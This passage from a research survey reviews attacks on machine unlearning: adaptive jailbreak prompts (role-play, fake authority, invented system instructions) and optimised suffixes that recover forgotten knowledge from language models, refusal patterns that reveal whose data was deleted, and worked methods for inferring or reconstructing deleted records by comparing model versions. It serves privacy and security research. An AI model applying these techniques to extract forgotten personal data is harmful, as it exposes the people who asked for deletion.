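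| Multi-turn extraction | 40.5 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| Cloze and multiple choice | 28.5 | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean of the six | 39.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Nullify leaks less than the original model in every family, so it improves privacy on this test. Its mean leakage also equals the retrained model's, but only because it leaks more than the retrained model in four families and less in the other two, and the differences total about 24 percentage points in each direction. An attacker who uses only prefix injection gets the answer from Nullify two and a half times as often as from a retrained model.

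Plain questions got more exact answers out of the original model and Nullify than any of the six families of hostile prompts did, so the hostile templates may distract a model more than they help the attacker. When asked directly, the original model gave the exact answer 97.5% of the time, the retrained model 8.5% and Nullify 25.3%. Rewording the questions changed these rates to 47.8%, 12.8% and 21.8%. For both kinds of question, Nullify's rate again falls between those of the retrained model and the original.

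The prompts were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not adjust them after seeing a reply. Nullify also protects only a service that the developer runs. The weights still contain everything, so anyone with a copy can switch off the correction and use the original model.

### Prompts that adapt

A more determined attacker changes the prompt until it works. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, automated this with a second language model that writes a hostile prompt, checks how much the reply reveals, and writes another if the attack failed. They tested four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, with eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, claims of authority and invented system instructions. The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time against the unlearned models, compared with 87.5% against the model without unlearning.

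Those figures may understate what unlearning achieved, because the scoring was generous. A third model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. To support this judge, the team reports that its scores correlated strongly with word overlap (r = 0.924). But on TOFU a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one, so a retrained model might also have scored above 0.2 often. The team did not attack a retrained model. When they checked ten replies by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven. The results therefore indicate that the unlearned model leaked slightly less than the original, but not how much more it leaked than a retrained model would have.

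Several of the methods had scored above 0.91 on Forget Quality, the result of a statistical test of whether an unlearned model answers ordinary questions as a retrained model would. A score near 1 means the test found no clear difference, but with only 40 questions about two authors in the forget set, the test could easily miss one. Translating the questions into seven other languages, without any hostile wording, produced leakage of only 2.95%.

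Attackers can also search for a suffix, a string of tokens to add after the question. The search begins with arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swaps them for others that make the forgotten answer more probable. The result usually looks like nonsense, but one suffix can work on many questions. Yuan, Jin and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, presented at a 2025 conference, tried this on ten Llama 3 models, each of which had unlearned a different target, such as a well-known author. They varied what the attacker knew:

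- the exact test questions;
- only the target, so that the attacker had to write other questions about it;
- neither, so that the attacker had to practise on different targets.

The suffixes helped in all three cases, but worked best when the attacker knew the test questions. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack recovered unlearned knowledge in 55.2% of questions. Much of that was available without an attack, since the suffix raised the score by at most 15.25 points. In the paper's main results, NPO models scored 40.3 on forget-set questions, down from 76.9 before unlearning. Even under attack, the unlearned models revealed much less than the original. The targets were real people whom Llama 3 had learned about in its original training, so retraining a model for comparison is impractical.

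The attacker did not need the unlearned model's weights. A suffix that Yuan and colleagues optimised on the original Llama 3 worked almost as well on the unlearned models, and sometimes better. A company that starts from a public model and keeps its unlearned version on its own servers is therefore still exposed, because an attacker can optimise the suffix on the public model and send it in an ordinary message.

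Reisizadeh and colleagues included a suffix search in their hidden-state study. Under this attack on TOFU, the original model's word overlap with the true answers was 0.306, compared with 0.219 for NPO and 0.241 for RMU. On news articles, the unlearned models again scored below the original, although the gap was small for one method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set (0.170 against 0.175).

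#### Asking around the answer

An attacker can ask about everything connected to a forgotten fact instead of looking for a trick phrase. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025) took a question that an unlearned model should no longer answer, such as where Harry Potter studied, and had a second model reason through it step by step. They turned each fact in that reasoning into a new question, removed near-duplicates, had people check the remaining questions, and put those to the unlearned model.

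Against a Llama model unlearned with Opt-Out, the attack succeeded on 62.5% of direct questions about Harry Potter, 35% of those where the answer only implied the forgotten fact, and 20% of indirect ones. (The paper's abstract attributes the 62.5% to a different method, but its results list it under Opt-Out.) In one reply, the model declined to name Harry's school but mentioned his "Hogwarts house" in the refusal. It also listed students from his house when asked about them.

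Some questions already contained the word "Hogwarts", so repeating it in a reply was little evidence of leakage. Sinha and colleagues also counted RMU as failing on 100% of questions, although its replies were largely gibberish, including one that listed birds and frogs over and over. Gibberish is not a useful answer, but it doesn't leak anything about Harry Potter. The tables give no success rates for the original model or for one that never trained on the books, so they can't show whether the unlearned models leaked more than either.

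#### Questions in pictures

If a model accepts images, attackers can also put their questions in a picture. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*, trained Google's Gemma 4 on invented private information, then used several methods to make it unlearn 5% of that information. They tried three attacks: hostile prompts, questions printed inside a picture, and repeated sampling. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the exact private keywords. The figures are success rates in per cent. Under repeated sampling, a question counts as a success if any reply revealed the answer.

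| Model | Hostile prompts | Question in a picture | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4 | 29.4 | 85.4 |
| SMFA | 57.5 | 17.2 | 68.0 |
| UNDIAL | 37.3 | 18.3 | 55.9 |
| ASU | 27.9 | 12.8 | 36.6 |
| IDK | 12.4 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| FPD | 8.2 | 9.2 | 16.0 |

IDK trains the model to say it doesn't know. SMFA does the same but filters the updates to protect other abilities. UNDIAL, ASU and the team's own method, FPD, train the model to imitate a weakened version of its original output.

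Every unlearned model leaked less than the original under every attack. Printing the question in a picture was the least effective attack on the original, so it mostly made the question harder for the model to answer. Gu and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, but they tested Gemma before it had learned any of the invented information. It almost never produced the right keywords on ordinary questions about the forget set. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain success rates of 30% or 60%, and most of what the attacks recovered is probably residual leakage.

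Methods that leaked less did not always lose more general ability. The original model averaged 46.5 on two tests of image understanding, compared with 35.1 after unlearning with IDK, which leaked least overall. FPD leaked almost as little but scored 39.8, above both SMFA and ASU, which leaked much more.

### Can the unlearned model leak more than the original?

In Reisizadeh and colleagues' hidden-state study, a model unlearned with RMU leaked more than the original when sampled repeatedly on TOFU. The study counted an answer as a leak if it implied the true one. With one answer per question, RMU had a leakage score of 17.4 and the original 26.7, so unlearning had helped. With the best of 64 sampled answers, RMU scored 96.7 and the original 84.3. The three other established methods in the same test scored between 75.9 and 80.5, all below the original.

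This result is hard to interpret. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity, which could make its answers more varied, and 64 varied guesses are more likely to include the truth than 64 similar ones. The automatic scorer may also have marked some garbled replies as correct. The comparison doesn't include a retrained model, which would help separate guessing from memory. In any case, leak@64 picks out the most revealing answer by comparing all 64 with the truth, while an attacker who doesn't know the truth has to work out which answer to believe. If RMU's correct answers are scattered among dozens of wrong ones, the attacker may learn less than from an original model that keeps repeating the right one.

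The other scores higher than the original model's come from models that were trained again after unlearning. The team fine-tuned unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles. Verbatim overlap rose from 13.9 to 78.9 with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, and from 22.5 to 73.2 with the method that combines gradient ascent and retain-set training. The original scored 56.3. But the fine-tuning itself taught the models some of those articles. The original did not get this extra training, and it might have reached a similar score if it had.

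So there is little evidence that unlearning makes a language model's answers leak more overall. But these tests measure average leakage, which can fall while some people's records become easier to identify, as Hayes and colleagues found with images.

### How a refusal reveals what was deleted

Unlearning can also create a new leak. Suppose a model answers questions about hundreds of people but refuses one question about one of them. Even if the answer stays hidden, the refusal suggests that somebody had it removed, a sign the original model would not have given.

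Most earlier attacks on unlearned models assume that the attacker already knows which question the model was meant to forget. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, set out to discover the question itself. Their attacker sees only the model's written replies and has no copy of the original. The attacker does have a collection of prompts that are not in the forget set, and the attack relies on the target's name appearing in some of them. This is plausible if someone asked for the removal of one private fact while public facts about them stayed in. The attack works as follows:

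1. It collects the names in the known prompts and turns the prompts into templates, such as "Where was [name] born?"
2. It puts names into templates, sends the questions, and scores how much each reply resembles a refusal, using a list of typical phrases and a measure of similarity in meaning.
3. It keeps an estimate of how likely each name is to be the target and how informative each template is, and uses these to choose the next question.
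4. It asks the leading candidates the same set of questions and compares how often the model refuses.
5. It puts the winning name into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses most clearly.

The estimate for each name is α/(α + β), and both numbers start at 1, so every name begins at 50%. An ordinary answer adds 1 to β. A refusal is rarer and more informative, so by default it adds 4 to α when the question contains one name. From the starting point, four ordinary answers lower a name's estimate to 17%, while a single refusal raises it to 83%. If a template draws refusals for many unrelated names, the attack gives it less weight. To choose each question, the attack draws a random value for every name and template from the range its estimate allows, then uses the highest. Names with high estimates therefore get most of the questions, but uncertain ones still get some.

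Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on three models and three datasets. The methods were NPO, direct preference optimization and LUNAR, which pushes the model's internal activity towards the state it is in when the model doesn't know an answer. Questions in the TOFU and DUSK datasets contain one name each, while those in PISTOL are about relations between two named entities.

| Dataset | Questions sent | Possible questions | Target identified | Forgotten prompts found | Share of reported prompts that were right |
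|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 500 | 1,278 | 100% | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| PISTOL | 1,000 | 18,216 | 100% | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 5,000 | 804,138 | 100% | 87.3% | 57.6% |

With as many questions as the attack used, random guessing identified the target on TOFU only 18.5% of the time. On PISTOL, asking every possible question succeeded 88.9% of the time, less often than the attack, because the models also refused questions about neighbouring relations. The attack avoids mistaking most of these relations for the target by returning to the leading candidates several times.

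A real prompt counted as "found" if a language model judged a reconstructed prompt to be on the same topic, even if the wording differed. About a third or more of the reported prompts were wrong, so the attacker gets a list of likely topics, some of them false. Such a list might be enough for someone looking for a patient's diagnosis.

Hiding the answer well gave no protection against this attack. On PISTOL, NPO's replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, the best possible score on an ordinary test, but the attack still found 96.1% of the forgotten prompts. LUNAR refused more selectively than direct preference optimization, so the attack found fewer of its forgotten prompts (78.0% on average, compared with 96.6%) but was right more often about those it reported (79.9%, compared with 58.6%).

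When the model had unlearned two people, the attack still ranked both above everyone else, but it sometimes got the number of unlearned people wrong. In the worst case, it identified 83.3% of them.

The attack was less reliable when the model refused questions about the target in much the same way as questions about unfamiliar people, as Gemma models treated with LUNAR did on TOFU. The attack identified the target in only half of the Gemma runs without a step that groups thousands of similar templates into a few dozen, and in all of them with that step.

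A general-purpose chatbot would be harder to search. TOFU has 223 candidate names, while a chatbot may hold information about millions of people. Many chatbots also already refuse personal questions about private individuals, so one more refusal would not stand out. The attack is more realistic against a specialised model used by a hospital, a law firm or an employer, where a curious insider can easily draw up a list of names.

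#### Other traces of unlearning

Any unusual response, not just an outright refusal, can lead an attacker to suspect unlearning. Sinha and colleagues describe a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and credited the series to a "Michael Coleman" and denied that it included a school called Hogwarts. They point out that someone who knows the books would notice the errors and suspect a deliberate removal. RMU's gibberish could raise the same suspicion.

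Unusually good forgetting can also be a clue, because a retrained model would sometimes guess the right answer. In Zhai and colleagues' test, the retrained model guessed correctly on 21% of cloze and multiple-choice prompts, compared with only 3% for Nullify.

Unlearning can also leave "knowledge holes", gaps in what a model can say about subjects close to the forgotten one, according to earlier research cited by Au and colleagues. They also describe an earlier attack, FUMA, that picks the forgotten item out of a list. The harm from such traces depends on how precisely they point to a person. Narrow refusals identify the target, while broad ones hide it among its neighbours but make the model less useful. PISTOL shows that a patient attacker can still find the target when refusals are broad.

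### Why a deletion request can be private

When an unlearned model refuses a question, the refusal can reveal private information contained in the question. Au and colleagues imagine a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers questions about the patient's other appointments but refuses one about HIV treatment, an attacker can guess the diagnosis. The paper gives a similar example of a legal assistant that refuses to discuss one company's planned purchase of another. An investor who found that refusal could guess that the purchase was planned.

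A deletion also confirms that the record was in the training data, so it reveals as much as a successful membership attack, even if the unlearned model keeps no trace of the record.

The request can also reveal something about the person's circumstances. A request based on withdrawn consent or unlawful processing may point to a dispute. An employer might draw conclusions on learning that a worker had asked for one complaint to be removed, and a journalist might investigate a politician who had one old story erased. In each case, the person wanted less attention but may attract more. Before the request, nothing in the model's behaviour distinguished their record from the others as sensitive.

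### Bringing forgotten data back

Someone who has the weights can also undo unlearning by training or compressing the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that a form of gradient ascent lowered a model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and that brief training on the same data brought it back to about 77%. Some of that recovery may be fresh learning, but training on retained or unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly. Compression needs no data. Quantization, a common form of compression, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, and *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that this can restore forgotten knowledge. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that many unlearning updates are so small that the old and new weights round to the same value. If weights range from −1 to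 1 and the compressed model stores each in 4 bits, the steps between values are 2/16 = 0.125 wide, and a change of 0.001 alters the rounded value less than 1% of the time. The compressed model is then almost the same as a compressed copy of the original, so it should leak about as much as that copy and no more. A developer could cause this by accident if they tested the full-size model and then released a smaller one. Xu and colleagues found that quantization and hostile prompts failed once repeated unlearning had made a model's performance collapse. After the most severe collapses, even retraining on the forget set could not bring the data back.

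## Telling whose data was deleted by comparing two versions

An attacker who has both the original and the unlearned model can look for records on which the two disagree. In an invented example, the original model gives the correct label of a patient's record a probability of 97%, and the unlearned model gives it 70%. The developer probably deleted that record. Both models would give about 97% for a record that stayed in the training data, and about 69% for one that was never in it.

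An attacker can't tell from either model alone that the record was deleted. The original model's 97% score could belong to an easy record it never trained on, and the unlearned model's 70% is an ordinary score for an unseen record. Retraining doesn't prevent the attack, because it removes the record's influence, and the comparison measures that influence. The added leakage is whatever the attacker learns beyond what the original model alone would have revealed.

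### Training a classifier to spot deletions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, turned this idea into an attack. Their attacker can query both models, sees the probability of every possible label, and has some data similar to the training data. The attacker:

1. sets aside part of this data as unseen records and trains a shadow original model on records from the rest;
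2. deletes one record and retrains, which gives a matching shadow unlearned model;
3. asks both shadow models about the deleted record and about an unseen one;
4. combines the two models' answers for each record into a list of numbers, labelled "deleted" or "unseen";
5. repeats this for many deletions and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of list apart;
6. asks the real models about the target record, combines their answers in the same way, and gives the result to the classifier.

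The team tried five ways of combining the two models' answers. Suppose the original model gives three labels probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, and the unlearned model gives them 30%, 50% and 20%. The attacker can join the two lists end to end or subtract one from the other. Each method also has a sorted version, which orders the original's probabilities from largest to smallest and rearranges the other list to match, giving 70, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 20. The fifth method keeps only the distance between the lists, here √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.24. Sorting improved the attack. Subtracting the lists worked better on models that generalise well, and joining them worked better on overfitted models, which are much more accurate on their training data than on new data.

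The attacker's own data doesn't have to match the target's closely. Shadow models trained on Instagram check-ins from New York worked almost as well against a model trained on Los Angeles check-ins (0.982) as against one trained on New York check-ins (0.986).

### Why the gain is largest on some models that barely overfit

Those two figures are AUCs. Here, the AUC is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen deleted record higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two deleted records score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unseen ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the deleted record scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

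Chen and colleagues deleted one record at a time, retrained from scratch, and compared their attack with an ordinary membership attack on the original model. They used five datasets: census records, traffic accidents, New York check-ins, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the results, and its second column gives the difference between accuracy on training data and on new data, in percentage points.

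| Model and data | Overfitting | Ordinary attack | Two-version attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, check-ins | 6.9 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, accidents | 2.1 | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Decision tree, census | 1.9 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 46.5 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 38.3 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Small neural network, census | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.3 | 0.496 | 0.511 |

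The two-version attack improved most on the ordinary attack when models had little overfitting. A model that generalises well is hardly more confident about its training data than about new data, so the ordinary attack is no better than guessing. The two-version attack instead uses the change in the model's output for a record after that record is deleted. On one decision tree, it gave the right answer higher confidence than the ordinary attack did for 85% of the records tested, so the gain did not come from a few unusual records.

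Decision trees show how this can happen. Chen and colleagues suggest that deleting one record may change the tree's structure, but a tree can leak even if its branches stay the same. Their trees had at most ten leaves, and a tree gives every record in a leaf the same probabilities, based on the mix of labels among the training records there. Deleting a record then changes the mix only in that record's leaf. An attacker can therefore tell from any change in these probabilities, however small, which leaf the deleted record was in. An unseen record in the same leaf would show the same change, which may be why the AUC is below 1.

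Good generalisation does not guarantee a large gain, though. The last two networks in the table overfit least, and the attack hardly beat guessing on either. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* reports a similar pattern in a ResNet-18, a widely used image network. Its attack chooses between three classes of record, so guessing is right a third of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 38% of the time when neither version overfit much, and 53% when both did. For neural networks at least, this counts against Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their attack depends little on overfitting. Their most striking results come from trees and logistic regression. These models are common in insurance and credit scoring, but the results are weak evidence about large networks.

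### When the service returns only a label

A company could hide the probabilities and return only the most likely label. Deleting one record rarely changes that label, so the AUC of Chen and colleagues' attack on the logistic regression model fell from about 0.97 to 0.55 or less.

Lu and colleagues got round this in 2022 with *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Unlearning without Dependence of Posteriors*, which introduced the first attack on unlearning that needs only predicted labels. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2025) explain in *Apollo* that the attack compares how well the two models' labels withstand small, deliberate changes to the input. The attacker alters a picture little by little until the label changes. A model usually tolerates more alteration of a picture it trained on, so the attacker can use the amount needed as a substitute for the hidden confidence. If a picture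 of a truck could take five units of noise before the deletion and only two afterwards, while an unseen picture could take about two both times, the truck picture was probably deleted.

Qian and colleagues compared these attacks in PrivUB, a benchmark of the privacy risks of unlearning. It covers 21 attacks and defences, 11 datasets, 10 models and 10 unlearning methods. For the membership tests on deleted data, the team trained ResNet-18 classifiers and unlearned the data by retraining. The figures are AUCs.

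| Attack | What the attacker sees | Chest X-rays | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack on the original alone | Probabilities | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.486 |
| Chen and colleagues | Probabilities | 0.600 | 0.723 | 0.660 |
| Chen and colleagues | Label only | 0.504 | 0.543 | 0.519 |
| Lu and colleagues, first attack | Label only | 0.793 | 0.725 | 0.952 |
| Lu and colleagues, second attack | Label only | 0.772 | 0.699 | 0.933 |

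On CIFAR-10, an attacker who saw only labels did far better than one who saw every probability but queried each picture only once. Hiding the probabilities is weak protection if attackers can send as many altered pictures as they like.

The rise from 0.486 to 0.952 probably overstates what the deletion added. PrivUB's ordinary attack appears weak, since its AUC of 0.486 is slightly worse than guessing, while Hayes and colleagues' attacks were right more than 78% of the time on CIFAR-10 classifiers before any unlearning, though those were different classifiers. The comparison also doesn't list a test that measures resistance to noise on the original model alone. Such a test might have identified many of the same pictures as training data, in which case much of the 0.952 would come from better probing and not from having two versions. Chen and colleagues' attack and the ordinary one use the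 same kind of answer, so comparing them is fairer, and the gain there on CIFAR-10 is 0.17.

### Deleted comments in language models

Du and colleagues built TULA-MI, a membership attack that compares two versions of a model, to target the age and income classifiers from their audit. They had fine-tuned these classifiers from the open language models Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b. AI agents based on GPT-4 wrote the comments in the training data, so neither model could have seen them before fine-tuning.

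The attack has two settings. In the strict one, the attacker gets a single number per query, such as the model's loss on the correct label, and has no data for training shadow models. The attacker flags a record as deleted if

|score after unlearning − score before unlearning| > γ

where γ is a chosen threshold.

In the relaxed setting, the attacker sees the models' raw scores for each label, knows their design and has similar data. For each target comment, the attacker trains some pairs of shadow models that learn and then unlearn it, and others that never see it and unlearn a different comment. A classifier then uses the comment's scores before and after unlearning, and the difference between them, to learn to distinguish the two cases. This attack did better than Chen and colleagues' because it learns a separate rule for each comment, as likelihood-ratio tests do, instead of applying one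 rule to all of them. It identified over 18% of the deleted comments while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of the unseen ones.

The result in the strict setting was more surprising. For Pythia-1.4b on the age data, with 64 audited comments, the next table shows how many comments the attacker identified correctly on average while making one mistake. If half of the 64 were deleted comments, guessing would find about two.

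| Unlearning method | Probability | Cross-entropy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.55 | 27.55 | 4.45 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.25 | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| Pushing outputs away from the original's | 10.2 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| NPO | 10.55 | 5.85 | 21.75 |
| Task vector | 13.95 | 4.7 | 18.05 |

(The task-vector method works out how further training on the forget set would change the weights, then applies the opposite change.)

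Retraining leaked far more than any approximate method when measured with cross-entropy scores, but it leaked least with the other two scores. All three scores are calculated from p, the probability the model assigns to the correct label: p itself, −log p (cross-entropy), and log(p/(1 − p)). Each score magnifies different changes in p, as three invented comments show.

| Comment | p before and after | Change in probability | Change in cross-entropy | Change in log-odds |
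|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99%, 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| B | 60%, 35% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| C | 30%, 10% | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.35 |

Each score ranks a different comment as the most changed. A threshold on cross-entropy catches comments whose probability fell to a small fraction of its earlier value, while log-odds are more sensitive to small drops in probabilities that were close to 1. Whether an unlearning method appears to leak data can therefore depend on which score is used.

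An attacker who receives one of these numbers can calculate the other two, so each method should be judged by its worst score. On that basis, retraining is still the leakiest, at 27.55, followed by NPO at 21.75 and gradient ascent at 18.2. The attacker would have to know which score works best against each method. The test was also small, covering one model and one dataset, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results don't support the idea that retraining protects people from an attacker who compares versions.

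These results are for classifiers. Du and colleagues avoided text generation because researchers lack a reliable way to test membership there. Qian and colleagues did apply Chen and colleagues' attack to GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and found that the attack still worked well, but none of these researchers tested a large chatbot.

### The cleaner the deletion, the clearer the difference

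Residual leakage is defined by comparison with a model retrained without the deleted data, so retraining has none by definition. But an attacker who compares the models from before and after a deletion can learn more when the developer retrains than when the developer uses a method that forgets badly. If a developer ignores a deletion request and re-releases the same model, the attacker finds no difference between the versions, and the person's record stays as exposed as it was before.

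*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* offers wider evidence. The next table gives F1 scores for how well its attack identified images deleted from a ResNet-18. The F1 score combines the share of deleted images the attack found with the share of images it labeled as deleted that actually were.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 79.7 | 55.3 | 91.2 |
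| SISA | 85.5 | 63.7 | 96.5 |
| Removing small weights | 76.7 | 59.5 | 90.2 |
| Scrub | 70.7 | 49.3 | 85.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 67.8 | 51.9 | 78.3 |

The two exact methods, retraining and SISA, were the most exposed on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On CINIC-10, one approximate method was more exposed than retraining. According to the paper, the attack does worse on approximate methods because the scores of some deleted records change as little as those of retained records, so it confuses the two. Results on Pythia-70m, a small language model, were similar but less consistent. On sentences with sentiment labels, the attack scored 71.1 on deleted records after retraining, 60.4 after NPO and 56.1 after gradient ascent. On news articles, NPO was slightly more exposed than retraining (58.4 against 58.0).

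The pattern has a limit, because an approximate method can also lower a record's probability more than retraining would. If retraining would lower it from 97% to 70%, a method that lowers it to 90% leaves a small difference between versions, while one that lowers it to 5% leaves a large one. Such over-unlearning is also visible in the new version alone. It may partly explain why NPO and gradient ascent leaked so much under log-odds in Du and colleagues' test.

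SISA's place at the top of the table conflicts with Chen and colleagues' findings. Their attack was weaker against SISA, so they recommended the method as a defense. They suggest that averaging the answers of several models, only one of which has changed, dilutes the effect of a deletion. The two teams used different data, models and attacks, so it's unclear which result would hold for a given service, and a service should test SISA before relying on it for protection.

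### Who has both versions?

Chen and colleagues argue that their attacker is realistic because anyone can query an online model and save the answers. If the answer for a record later changes, the attacker knows that the model has been updated. Du and colleagues also consider attacks by business partners, who may receive the full weights and then a corrected copy after each deletion. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* points out that commercial platforms such as DataRobot and H2O.ai keep successive versions of a model. However, a platform can store old versions for its customers without letting outsiders query them.

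Tang and colleagues disagree, saying that attackers often can't access the original version, especially when a company hosts the model and customers can reach only the current one. Their attack therefore uses only the unlearned model's labels. It looks for altered inputs that the unlearned model would classify differently from a retrained one, so it works only against approximate methods, whereas the two-version attacks also work against retraining.

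Saved answers from the old model narrow the disagreement, but only for attackers who planned ahead. Chen and colleagues' method requires the attacker to have had the target's record and asked the old model about it before the deletion. For the label-only attack, the attacker must also have measured how much noise the old model tolerated, which can take many queries per record. An employer, insurer or former partner who already holds someone's file could meet these requirements, unlike a stranger who becomes curious only after the deletion.

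*Dual-View Inference Attack* argues that people who ask for a deletion will query both versions of the model to check that it worked. They already know about their own deletion, so this access creates a privacy risk only if they use it against others. The paper's attack targets people whose data stayed in the training set.

Real updates also mix many changes together. When Chen and colleagues deleted 0.2% of the training records at once, the AUC against their logistic regression model fell from 0.972 to 0.842, because the effects of the deletions partly masked one another. Adding new records at the same time made little difference. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* reports the opposite effect in neural networks, where larger deletions were easier to detect. This may be because retraining a network randomly shifts every score a little, which can obscure the effect of a small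 deletion. The experiments in both papers compare versions trained in the same way on nearly the same data. If a company also changed the model's design or training recipe, the model's outputs would change for everyone, and none of these tests shows how well deletions could still be detected.

Even a good attack is poor at identifying deleted records when only a small share of the candidates were deleted. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates had their data deleted, and the attacker does as well as Du and colleagues did in the relaxed setting, finding 18% of deleted records and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The attacker will flag about two deleted records and ten unseen ones, so most of the flags will be wrong. A flag is much more useful to someone who already suspects that a particular person's data was deleted, because it multiplies the odds that the suspicion is right by 180.

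Published weights remove most of these obstacles, since anyone who kept the original can test any record against both releases as often as they like. The risk is greatest when the deletion is the only difference between the releases, as it would be if a developer promptly published a corrected model after each deletion request. The attacker can then also compare the weights directly.

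## Reconstructing deleted data from two versions of a model

A membership attack can only test a record that the attacker already has or can guess. A reconstruction attack doesn't need the record, so someone who has never seen a patient's file could learn what was in it.

### How one deletion changes a linear regression

The clearest case is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a coefficient and adding the results. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who deletes one person's record and retrains the model. The attacker has the coefficients from before and after the deletion and some records of other people from the same population, but none of the training data.

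Let X be the table of training records, with one row per person, and let y be the list of true values that the model should predict. Training chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. These original coefficients, β⁺, satisfy

XᵀXβ⁺ = Xᵀy

The developer now deletes a record with features x and true value t. Its contribution disappears from both sides, so the new coefficients, β⁻, satisfy

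(XᵀX − xxᵀ)β⁻ = Xᵀy − xt

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

XᵀX(β⁺ − β⁻) = x(t − xᵀβ⁻)

The bracket on the right is a single number, d, the new model's error on the deleted record. It is related to the original model's error on that record, e = t − xᵀβ⁺, which statisticians call the residual. Multiplying both sides by xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹ turns the left side into the difference between the two models' predictions for the record, which equals d − e. The right side becomes hd, where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x is the record's leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the record pulled the original model towards itself. So d − e = hd, which means d = e/(1 − h), and

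β⁺ − β⁻ = (XᵀX)⁻¹x · e/(1 − h)

The change in the coefficients is therefore the deleted record x multiplied by a matrix and an unknown number. The attacker can cancel the matrix by multiplying the change by XᵀX. Similar public records give a good estimate of XᵀX because it contains only totals over everyone in the training data, such as the sum of everyone's squared age. This multiplication leaves x times the unknown number. Most regressions include a constant feature that equals 1 for every person, so the attacker gets x by dividing the result by its entry for that feature.

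Suppose an insurer uses data on 1,000 people to predict yearly costs in euros from age and number of hospital stays. Deleting one person's record changes the coefficients as follows (all data are invented).

| | Constant | Age in decades | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 150 | 400 |
| After | 208 | 148 | 398 |
| Before minus after | −8 | 2 | 2 |

From public records, the attacker estimates that the average age is 4 decades and the average number of stays is 1. The average of age squared is 18, that of stays squared is 2, and that of age times stays is 5. Multiplying the changes by these averages gives

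- constant: 1 × (−8) + 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 2
- age: 4 × (−8) + 18 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 14
- stays: 1 × (−8) + 5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 6

The constant has to be 1, so the attacker divides everything by 2 and learns that the record the insurer deleted belonged to someone aged 70 (7 decades) who had been in hospital three times. Using averages instead of totals makes no difference, because the division cancels the factor of 1,000.

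An attacker who knows that there were 1,000 records can also calculate the person's costs. The new model's error on the record is 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 euros, and its prediction is 208 + 7 × 148 + 3 × 398 = 2,438 euros, so the actual costs were 4,438 euros.

The estimate from public data doesn't have to be perfect. If the people in the public sample were a year older on average but otherwise varied in the same way, the attacker would get an age of 68 and 2.8 hospital stays. Rounding the coefficients causes a larger error. If the insurer published them to the nearest ten euros, only the constant would visibly change, and the same calculation would return the average person, aged 40 with one hospital stay.

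The equation also implies that the attack fails if the original model predicted the person's costs exactly, because e is then 0 and the coefficients don't change. If the insurer deletes ten people at once, the attacker recovers only a mixture of their records, weighted toward the people whose costs the new model predicts badly.

### Why simple models are not safe

Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on income data for three US states from the 2018 American Community Survey. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. The attacker didn't know the size of the penalty and assumed it was zero, but still reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly.

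These models had memorised very little. They explained only 28% to 31% of the variation in income, and a strong membership attack using 64 shadow models was hardly better than guessing when it had just one version of a linear model. The developer also retrained fully after each deletion, which left no residual leakage, so almost everything the attacker learned was added leakage.

The method extends to models without an exact formula for the change. It relies on gradients, which describe how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. At the end of training, the gradients of all the training records add up to zero. Deleting a record upsets this balance, and retraining moves the weights until the remaining gradients cancel again. If g is the deleted record's gradient, n the number of records and H a matrix describing how the average loss curves around the original weights, then

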